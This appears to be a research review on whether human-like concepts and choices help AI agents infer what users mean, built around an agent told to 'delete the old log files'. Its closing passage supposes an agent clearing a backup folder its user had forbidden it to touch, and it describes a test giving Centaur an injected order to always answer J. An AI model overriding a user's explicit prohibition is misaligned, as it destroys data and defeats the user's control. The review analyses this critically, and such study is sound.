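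Researchers could run a first test on instructions using existing brain recordings. They could make three copies of one instruction-tuned model and train the first to predict the recordings, the second to predict scrambled versions of them, and the third to predict the representations of another language model. They would then give all three copies the same vague requests, some with gaps that most people would fill the same way and some that depend on facts only the user knows. If brain similarity helps in the way its supporters hope, the first copy should choose the usual default more often than the other two on the first kind of request. On the second kind, it should be no better at guessing the answer, though it might be quicker to ask the user.

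## Testing whether shared concepts help a model infer intent

Researchers can measure concept similarity without a brain scanner by asking a model and people which things are alike, then checking how well their answers match. This measure is more relevant to the log-file agent than a brain score is, because an agent that groups things as people do might also fill gaps in instructions as people do. The best argument for this link comes from probability theory.

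### How a listener infers an intent

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It gives the probability that a user has the intent g after giving the instruction u:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) × P(g′)

P(g), the prior, is how likely the intent was before the user said anything. P(u | g), the likelihood, is the chance that someone with that intent would phrase the request this way. The sum runs over every intent the listener can represent.

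Suppose the agent considers three readings of "delete the old log files". The priors and likelihoods below are invented.

| What the user wants gone | Prior | Chance of this phrasing | Prior × chance | Probability after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs older than 30 days | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 60% |
| Logs older than a year | 20% | 30% | 0.06 | 30% |
| Every log except the active one | 40% | 5% | 0.02 | 10% |

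The first reading, clearing a backlog, and the last, clearing nearly everything, have equal priors, but people who want everything gone seldom say "old". A listener that didn't know how people phrase things would treat the wording as equally likely under all three readings. It would have only the priors to go on, so it couldn't choose between the first reading and the last.

Human-like concepts could improve every part of this calculation. They affect which intents the listener considers. If the user means the log files from the old server but the listener cannot represent that reading, the listener gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Human-like concepts could also make the prior more realistic, since people who know what logs are for know why someone might want to keep them.

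Shared concepts could also help a model estimate the likelihood, which is how probable an instruction's wording is given a particular goal. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), artificial agents interpret an instruction by using their own rule for giving instructions. In effect, they check which goal would have led them to use the same words. This works only to the extent that the agent and the speaker phrase things alike.

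Language models may interpret language less like people than they seem to. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models matched people's ratings of sentences better than they matched which sentences people treat as alike. The match was also weaker for sarcasm and Gen Z slang than for conventional sentences. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that post-training a model on the responses people prefer can make it less likely to produce the responses people would give themselves. If the same is true of requests, an agent that uses itself as a stand-in for the user will misjudge what the user's wording means.

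A listener can also make up for a poor prior by observing the situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bayesian assistant that treats the user as someone with a plan for both of them. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the user would be to describe that plan in the words used. In one simulated household task, the user puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out how many to get.

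The assistant inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that was given the same information, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters. Yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treated every goal as equally likely at the start, so the assistant had no information about which goals people usually have. Much of its advantage came from combining the user's words with their earlier actions. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) proposes a similar model of how people infer goals. The log-file agent could do something comparable by reading the company's retention policy before deleting anything, which would require no special similarity to a human brain.

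### When the user's concepts differ from the listener's

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue more directly for shared concepts in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's values from their actions. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

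The standard method infers only the person's values, R, from the path ζ that the person took. Rane and colleagues instead infer the values together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of how the world works:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They tested both methods on three small mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't notice. In the hardest case, a walker who preferred the pink goal could reach it in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method concluded with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly chose pink. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 per cent also got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the easier cases.

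The possible loss from ignoring a person's picture of the world grows quickly with how far ahead the person plans. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss that is proportional to the mismatch between that picture and reality, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much the next step's rewards count relative to the present step's. That factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9. The limit describes the worst case, so the loss from a typical mistake may be far smaller.

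The successful method in this experiment had to represent the user's concepts, including ones that differed from its own, so the result supports a slightly different claim from the one about similarity. The method had information about the shortcuts and allowed for the possibility that the walker didn't, but the researchers had specified in advance which concept might be missing. The log-file user might ask for a deletion believing that a nightly backup keeps copies, when the backup stopped working in March. An agent with the same false belief would delete the only copies. An agent that had correct information about the backup but ignored the user's belief would infer that the user didn't mind losing them.

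In a position paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) warn that the same words can stand for different concepts. They cite an image classifier that had learned to label images "wolf" when there was snow in the background. They also point out that people adjust their concepts to each other as they talk, rather than relying on a match from the start. This suggests that a model that converses well could partly make up for a poor initial match.

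### Whether models share people's concepts

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) provides some of the best brain evidence. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues looked for parts of the brain that respond to a concept however people encounter it. They used brain recordings of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "emotion", each presented in sentences, in clouds of related words, and next to pictures.

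For each voxel, the researchers listed the average response to every concept in each format. They then averaged the correlations between the lists:

C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)]

A voxel scores high on C if, for instance, it responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in all three formats. Across 360 brain areas, 15 language and vision-language models better predicted the areas with more consistent responses. The correlation between consistency and prediction performance was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, partly because some visual areas respond to images without representing concepts consistently. Prediction still improved with consistency in one region that hardly responds to language as such.

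The result for sentences may be flawed. Each concept came with several sentences, and Ryskina and colleagues tested their regressions on a held-out fifth of the material. If sentences about birds appeared in both the training and test data, a regression could have learned how strongly a voxel responds to birds in general. The word clouds avoid this problem because the researchers averaged the responses to each concept's clouds into one. So the models probably share something with the brain beyond grammar and sentence length. But the people in the scanner were thinking about single words, which is very different from deciding which log files count as old.

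In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared how closely models' concepts match people's with how well the same models follow instructions. They asked 77 open models questions about 128 everyday things, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car, and collected 35,000 answers from each model. They used the answers to map each model's concepts, with similar things close together, and measured how well each map fitted one built from the judgements of 12,340 people.

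Concept similarity had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. This is among the most direct evidence for the claim, but there are three reasons to discount it. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, so it barely tests whether a model can infer what an instruction leaves unstated. Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor of concept similarity, and could alone have raised both scores. Finally, the similarity test told models to "respond only with the item name", so a model that follows instructions badly may give erratic answers and appear to have strange concepts.

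Two other results from Studdiford and colleagues count against a close link. Some open models had higher concept similarity than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite much lower scores on other benchmarks. FastText, a static list of word embeddings that can't follow instructions, also scored notably high. Similarity was lower for words with several meanings, such as "log", and higher for more concrete words.

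The study also compared copies of models that developers had released from different stages of post-training. Concept similarity tended to rise after training on people's preferences, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that such training made models less likely to respond as people would. A model can therefore become more human-like in how it sorts things even as its writing becomes less so.

### Whether shared concepts help a model learn

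If a user corrects the log-file agent once, the agent should apply the correction to similar cases. For example, an agent corrected for deleting copies in the backup folder should also leave the copies in the archive alone. The agent's concepts determine which cases it treats as similar, so researchers have tested whether human-like concepts help models learn from few examples.

Much of this work predates today's agents. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The models most similar to people were best at learning new categories from a few examples, the least similar came second, and those in the middle did worst. On photographs chosen because they fool most vision models, the five most similar models identified 60 per cent correctly, the middle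 five 10 per cent and the least similar five 31 per cent.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shape from a game. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob whether it is closer to one familiar object or another. If Bob's representation gives the opposite answer with probability ε, each of Alice's answers carries this many bits of information:

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

An answer from Alice gives Bob 0.53 bits of information when they disagree 10 per cent of the time, and none when they disagree 50 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it gives him 0.53 bits again, because he can learn to reverse whatever she says.

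But the theory may not explain the real results for the models least similar to people. Two unrelated systems would disagree about half the time, so the theory predicts an upturn only for models whose judgements are systematically the reverse of people's. It seems more likely that some of the least similar models had other representations that worked well. Either way, models did not need to be similar to humans to learn fast. Similarity accounted for about 20 per cent of the differences in learning from one example, and the link weakened when the test images looked less like those used to measure similarity.

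*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* provides stronger evidence, because Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed how similar existing models were to humans. (Muttenthaler also co-authored the 2023 paper on representational alignment.) They first adjusted one large vision model to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They then used it to label a much larger set of picture triplets, and trained other models on the labels.

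Before the training, one model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar textures or colours. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Learning from a single example improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and accuracy on the photographs that fool most models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So making a model's concepts more human-like can help it generalise. The human data were ordinary judgements rather than brain scans.

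Fixed concepts are still only part of what people use. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the three next to a picture of a deer, they picked the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. The researchers made the similarity between pictures i and j depend on a context picture c:

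s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's representations of the two pictures, and the matrix A_c gives some of their features more weight in that context. This weighting improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15 per cent, even helping the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already made more human-like. "Old" needs the same flexibility, since the ages at which a log and a contract count as old differ by years. But the researchers supplied the context by showing the model the deer, and a model can't adjust to context it hasn't been given.

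### Learning what people value

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) moved from pictures to values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and had people rate them for ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. Simple learning programs then chose among the actions and received the human ratings as rewards. To judge which actions were alike, each program used similarity scores from one of 20 language models. It learned from 25 actions and then chose among the other 25.

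The programs whose tables were closer to human judgements generally did better. For morality, the correlation between similarity to human judgements and average reward on the new actions was 0.63. A program with a table based on people's similarity judgements made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 on the new actions, compared with 438 for a program with a table based only on the length of each description.

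Difficulty was the exception, as programs with more human-like tables didn't do better at predicting how hard people would find new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty depends on the person, so the average rating reflects less of a shared view. People may also differ on what counts as an old log file, but they agree more, as they do about morality, that you shouldn't delete a colleague's work.

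They also ran the morality task with nine large language models that chose actions themselves. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice while learning, and the correlation between human similarity and reward was only 0.10. The task was too easy for these models to be a strong test, so this is only weak evidence that extra similarity adds little once post-training has taught a model the common standard.

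People can also benefit when a machine represents things as they do. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had machines teach 480 people to sort items on a grid into categories. The teacher could reveal only a few labelled examples, and its arrangement of the items sometimes differed from the student's. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, a teacher with a similarity of 0.8 that mislabelled 40 per cent of the items did about as well as a perfectly accurate teacher with a similarity of 0.3.

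Like a teacher, a user who gives an agent an instruction chooses a few words and relies on the listener to generalise as intended. The experiment suggests that even a correct instruction can fail when the two sides' representations don match. The students had only one lesson and couldn't ask questions, so a good initial match mattered more than it would in a conversation. In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues also had teachers choose one set of examples for a whole class. The benefit of adapting to the students fell quickly as the class grew and its members' representations became more varied. A model trained to match people on average has the same problem, because it must serve a very large number of people whose representations differ.

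### The commonest reading and this user's reading

Suppose the probabilities in the log-file table are right, so that 60 per cent of users who give the instruction mean logs older than 30 days, 30 per cent mean logs older than a year, and 10 per cent mean everything except the active log. An agent that always chooses the most common reading is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an agent with odd priors that always clears everything except the active log. Human-like concepts could plausibly account for that gain.

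After that, becoming more human-like can make the agent worse. If it varied its choices exactly as people vary in what they mean, it would be right with probability

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

An agent that interprets instructions like a randomly chosen person never guesses intent more accurately than one that always picks the most common reading, and it usually does worse. The first agent's chance of being right is the sum of the squared probabilities of the readings. That sum can't exceed the largest probability, because each square is at most the probability itself times the largest one, and the probabilities add up to 1.

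More knowledge about people in general will not raise the 60 per cent, because the rest depends on private context. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured similarity to a group average and acknowledged that it might not represent any individual. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models that, on the broadest comparisons, agreed with the majority's choice 66 to 69 per cent of the time, while individual people agreed with the majority of the others only 62 per cent of the time. A model can be better than most people at giving the typical answer and still have no way to detect that a particular user is untypical.

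The most likely reading of a request may not be the best one to act on either. The assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that deleting logs the user wanted to keep counts as a loss of 100, and leaving unwanted ones behind counts as a loss of 1. Deleting everything older than 30 days has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 30.1, while deleting only what is older than a year has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The second choice does not match what 70 per cent of users meant, but it deletes nothing that any user wanted to keep, even for those whose auditors need twelve months of records.

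One answered question, such as "How far back should I keep them?", can settle the matter, and it is worth asking whenever it bothers the user less than that remaining 0.7. But to know when to ask, the agent has to recognise that users differ, and human-like concepts might help with this. After training, the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied were more uncertain about the comparisons that people took longer to make. On the broadest comparisons, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5. An agent that is unsure where people hesitate has a reason to ask in the right places, but these models were sorting pictures and could not ask anyone.

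## Comparing the errors and choices of models and people

A person and a model can agree completely about which things are alike and still act differently when given the same task. Researchers therefore also measure behavioural similarity, which is how well a model predicts or reproduces people's responses, including their mistakes. If the log-file agent behaved more like a person, it could default to the choices people usually make, and its user could find its mistakes easier to foresee.

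### Measuring shared mistakes

Two systems that are usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore proposed error consistency, which measures how much more often two systems succeed or fail together on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Suppose a person handles 90 per cent of a set of requests correctly and an agent handles 80 per cent correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the requests and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, so they would agree on 74 per cent by chance. With p₁ and p₂ as the two accuracies, the expected agreement is

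c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the person and the agent agree on 80 per cent of the requests, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different requests.

Even a κ as low as 0.23 makes a practical difference. Out of 100 requests, the agent and the person both get the same 5 wrong, compared with only 2 expected by chance. If the person checks the agent's decisions and misses exactly the errors he or she would have made, 5 bad decisions get through instead of 2. Human-like mistakes are therefore harder for a person to catch, although they may be easier to foresee in general.

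The measure can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ, and in this example its maximum is 0.62. It also counts each response only as right or wrong, so a person who deletes too few logs and an agent that deletes every file on the server are scored as agreeing. And it is unstable when mistakes are rare. If a person and an agent each get 98 of 100 requests right, κ is −0.02 when their mistakes don't overlap and 0.49 when they share one. Researchers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for people and agents, which excludes many of the tasks that people would give an agent.

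Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare how 16 vision networks and groups of ten people sorted altered pictures into categories such as car, dog and chair. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes, and objects shown with the texture of a different object. People agreed with each other about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with each other even more. But κ between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the mismatched textures.

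They also tested a network called CORnet-S, which other researchers had described as the "current best model" of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Its mistakes resembled those of an ordinary network, not those of people. So at least in 2020, a vision network could be unusually similar to the brain without making human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues add that even a high κ would not prove that two systems work the same way, since different methods can fail on the same items.

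### Stories and stoves

Language models come much closer to people's mistakes on some tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. A listener does something similar with a vague request. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end of the story "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The question is whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. (It was the phone.)

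The experiment used 160 such items, and each of the 120 participants answered 40 of them. People were right 79 per cent of the time. Eight language models answered the same items, and the share of models that got an item right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after correcting for item length. People were right 85 per cent of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 49 per cent of the time on items that at least three quarters got wrong.

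That last figure is about what people would get by tossing a coin. Some of these items may have no clear answer, or the answer key may be wrong, and then people and models would fail together even if they think differently. Arthur reads the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems and had not memorised the answers. That may be right, but flawed items could also explain the shared errors.

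Models also wrote longer reasoning on the items that people took longer to answer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after correcting for length. The length of an agent's reasoning might therefore be a rough signal of when to ask, like the uncertainty of the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) reports stranger mistakes that people and models share. The researchers asked 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday causes and effects. In one question, the stew is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the stew gets either warmer or colder. Fewer than 1 per cent of people answered "colder", which is correct because the stew isn't on the stove. When the researchers replaced the stew with coffee, 79 per cent got it right.

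People averaged 71 per cent on these questions. When the researchers had another group retry the questions it had missed, people tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests the errors weren't just carelessness. Models had trouble with the same types of question. A small open model, gemma-4-12b, matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and people's accuracy across 22 types of question.

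But gemma-4-12b was right only 61 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above people, and matched people less closely because they avoided mistakes that people made. Anyone choosing an agent by behavioural similarity to people on this test would have picked one of the less accurate models.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models and found some attention heads that responded to particular content, such as whether a sentence was about a painting or a mountain, and others that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of". Switching off the content heads reduced the models' match with people much more than switching off the relation heads did. The models therefore resembled people largely because they reacted to details that should have made no difference.

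Studdiford and Lupyan point out that such details often matter in everyday life. An agent should be more careful with "delete the old contracts" than with "delete the old log files", although the two instructions have the same form. But the same habit could produce the stew mistake. An agent used to requests about clearing a full disk might delete files because a disk is full, without noticing that the files are on a different disk.

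### Counting coffee mugs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on a Google benchmark of tasks that look simple but that leading models sometimes fail. A typical prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve sorting lists, following formatting rules or reading charts.

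Four people attempted each of 315 candidate prompts, without calculators or other tools, and got 80 per cent right. They were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 per cent) and most accurate on vision (84 per cent). The 18 models showed the reverse order, from 98 per cent on mathematical tasks down to 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, and models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

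The models' accuracies come from the 136 prompts that passed later checks, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Even so, this is far from the 0.67 that Arthur found. In the final set, prompts that all four people solved were no easier for models than prompts that three of them solved. Users would find it hard to predict what an agent with this profile could do, because a task being easy for them would not indicate whether the agent could do it.

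The model and people still made some of the same mistakes. In 8 per cent of its wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail. When people were asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. Users who give unusual instructions have reason to worry about this kind of error, because an agent could carry out the ordinary version of the request.

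### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

A positive correlation in one study and a negative one in another need not contradict each other. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if it looked easy for a person and at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. These rules exclude most of the tasks that people and models both handle well, as well as tasks that would be hard for both, and it is these two kinds of task that produce agreement.

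A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a person and a model attempt 100 tasks, and a researcher then removes some of them:

| Tasks kept | Both right | Both wrong | Only the person wrong | Only the model wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 0.38 |
| After removing 50 that both got right | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| After also removing 10 that both got wrong | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | −0.25 |

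The result has gone from a fair amount of similarity to less than chance, even though the person and the model are the same. The real selection was less drastic, because a single error by one model was enough to keep a prompt. The published figures are not enough to work out how much of the −0.64 the selection explains.

The way the items were selected may have biased Arthur's result in the opposite direction. They came from a public collection whose creators used an older language model to pick pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart. That could leave more items with no clear answer, which would raise the correlation.

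The range of tasks also matters. Arthur's items are all short stories with two possible explanations, so they differ mainly in how plausible each explanation sounds, and models have learned about plausibility from text that people wrote. Google's benchmark mixes tasks that use very different abilities. Most people count mugs easily but lose their place when reordering a long string of letters, while current models find the counting harder. Deleting old log files depends on understanding language and everyday purposes, so the story items are probably the better guide to it. But choosing between two explanations that a researcher has supplied is easier than noticing that an instruction has several readings.

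Word puzzles offer a way to compare models and people without picking tasks that models fail. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) collected 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Three people attempted each puzzle, and the table shows how often two models solved the ones that people found hardest and easiest.

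| Model | Puzzles that nobody solved | Puzzles that all three people solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 73% | 95% |

Both models did better on the puzzles that people found easy, but the gap between easy and hard puzzles fell from 48 points to 23 in about fifteen months of progress. As a model improves, what people find hard becomes a worse guide to where it will fail, because it can do many things that people can't.

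Word frequency may also explain some of the remaining similarity. In the puzzles, common answers were easier than rare ones for both people and models. Both will have seen common words more often, which could make those words easier to find even if people and models search for them differently.

### Easy tasks without a guarantee

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that people's sense of difficulty was only a partial guide to where an earlier generation of models made mistakes. Tasks that people found easy were also easier for the models, but making the models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced any range of easy tasks in which they made no mistakes.

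Models' error rates on easy tasks are much lower now than they were then, but models still make some mistakes. Google's benchmark groups its prompts into families of four, which pose the same kind of problem with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent of single attempts right, and it got all 16 attempts right (four at each version) in 92.4 per cent of families. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the figures were 95.6 and 80.5 per cent.

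When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of problems, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. If it had failed because it lacked an ability, it should have failed on most of them. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and mostly solved the others, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic.

So something in the wording or the picture causes these failures, and different models share it, but people can't easily see what it is. This is close to the alien errors that worried Zador, and a user could hardly adapt to an agent that handles backups correctly in three phrasings and deletes them in the fourth. (The study doesn't show how people would do on the same test, since each person attempted only one version from a family.)

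### Following instructions and choosing like a person

Much of the research on behavioural similarity concerns choices with no right answer, such as which of two gambles to take. These choices are closer to the question of defaults. If human-like choices helped a model follow instructions, then training a model to follow instructions might also make its choices more human-like.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the opposite. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript describes a whole session in words. In one, the participant sees items such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and has to press one key if the word exists in English and another if it doesn't. The model reads the transcript and predicts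 each key the person pressed.

The score for a response is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's response. Lower scores are better. With two keys, a model that gives each a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69, and one that gives 90 per cent to the key the person pressed scores 0.11. Because the score is based on what the person did, a model gets no credit for answering correctly when the person answered wrongly.

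Post-trained models predicted people less well than the base models they came from in almost every comparison. The researchers express the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. It averaged 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images. These are small effects, since two bell curves 0.11 apart would overlap by about 96 per cent. But in the Qwen family of open models, the loss from instruction tuning has grown with each generation:

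| Generation | Loss of human-likeness after instruction tuning (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the divergence comes from post-training. It was greatest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the rules of thumb and biases that a base model picks up from human text. Overconfidence, which they also considered, can't be the whole explanation. It would make post-trained models underestimate how variable people are but leave their top guesses as accurate as before, and those guesses got worse too.

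Instruction tuning therefore makes models much better at doing what people ask and slightly worse at predicting what people do, even though it raised the brain scores of some models. Human-like choices evidently don't make a model follow instructions. That doesn't mean human-likeness gets in the way, because the drop in prediction accuracy could be a side effect of removing mistakes that no user wants, such as the one about the stew. Psych-201 can't show whether post-training also damages a model's useful sense of what people usually mean, because its transcripts record what people did in experiments, not what they wanted when they gave an instruction.

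### A model trained to choose like people

Post-training can also make a model more human-like if that is its purpose. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained further on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 covered 160 experiments, about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. The training scored only the model's predictions of human responses. It did not score predictions of the experimenter's instructions or the results of a choice, and it did not reward the model for carrying out instructions.

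The researchers tested the model on people who weren't in its training data, and then on experiments that differed more and more from that data. One experiment replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a gambling task that previously had only two. The table gives the negative log-likelihood in each test.

| Test | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
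| New people in familiar experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| New cover story | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A third option | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.92 | 1.65 |

On familiar experiments, the improvement from 0.58 to 0.44 means the typical probability Centaur gave to a person's actual choice was about 64 per cent, up from 56 per cent. In all but one experiment, Centaur also beat the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

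Training on human choices also improved Centaur's match with brain activity. The clearer evidence comes from scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a two-step game. Centaur's activity predicted these scans better than Llama's did. Most recordings in this field, unlike these scans, don't show people making decisions. For people who were only reading, the gain was tiny. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the Centaur paper, reports an average improvement in correlation of 0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). The improvement was not significant in any single layer.

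Critics dispute that any of this is evidence that Centaur thinks like a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to match Centaur's results by other means. They gave five ordinary language models information about how rewards worked in the two-step game, without training them on human choices, and report a similar fit to human decisions. The comparison with Centaur is rough because they had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times. They also report a high similarity to the brain scans from a procedure that doesn't use the models' internal activity.

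For the log-file agent, it hardly matters whether Centaur thinks like a person, as long as it makes human-like choices and follows instructions. Centaur's choices were more human-like than those of any earlier model, and Liu and Ding tested whether it follows instructions.

### "Always output the character J"

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) used the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In the garden task, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. They see how leafy and branchy a tree is, press I to plant it or J to reject it, and then learn how many points they got. The other three were a gambling task in which neighbouring options give similar rewards, a task of judging something from several cues, and a task of learning to earn rewards under several related sets of conditions.

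A normal Centaur prompt contains the instructions for the experiment and a running record of what the person saw and did. Liu and Ding changed these parts in three ways and compared Centaur's predictions with those of the specialised psychological models.

| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-free | The record without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
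| Context-free | Only the sequence of keys that the person pressed | 2 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | An order always to answer J, then the record | 4 of 4 |

The misleading instruction told Centaur to output the letter J wherever the record marked a response, ignore everything before and after, and treat this rule as more important than any other. Some press accounts inaccurately describe the instruction as "choose option A".

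A model that followed the instruction would have done very badly on this test. Suppose it gave J a probability of 99 per cent every time, and the person pressed J on half of the trials. It would score 0.01 on those trials and 4.6 on the rest, for an average of 2.3, more than three times worse than guessing. Centaur did well because it kept predicting the person's choices and mostly ignored the instruction.

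Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and depends on superficial regularities in the data. The context-free condition supports part of this conclusion. Centaur had only a string of keys in that condition, so it can only have used patterns such as people's tendency to repeat a choice or to switch. An earlier study that Liu and Ding cite removed only the crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models.

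But Centaur did use the instructions to some extent. It predicted people significantly better with the original prompts than in any of the three altered conditions, on all four tasks. Shortcuts on these tasks also don't explain everything it can do. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks it had not been trained on, and it predicted people better than its base model by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That gain is about twice the size of the losses from ordinary post-training.

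The test with the letter J is also a little unfair for a model meant to predict people. The prompt gave an order to always press J, then showed the record of someone who kept pressing I as well. Anyone asked to guess that person's next key should conclude that the person isn't following the order. Centaur's answer didn't follow the order either, but it was a reasonable prediction, and its training had rewarded only prediction.

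The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether Centaur understands language, but good evidence that choosing like people and obeying an instruction are separate skills, so a model can get much better at one without acquiring the other. An agent with Centaur's habits could be dangerous in the log-file case. If its user told it never to touch the backup folder, but the server's history showed that administrators usually clear it, the agent might clear it too.

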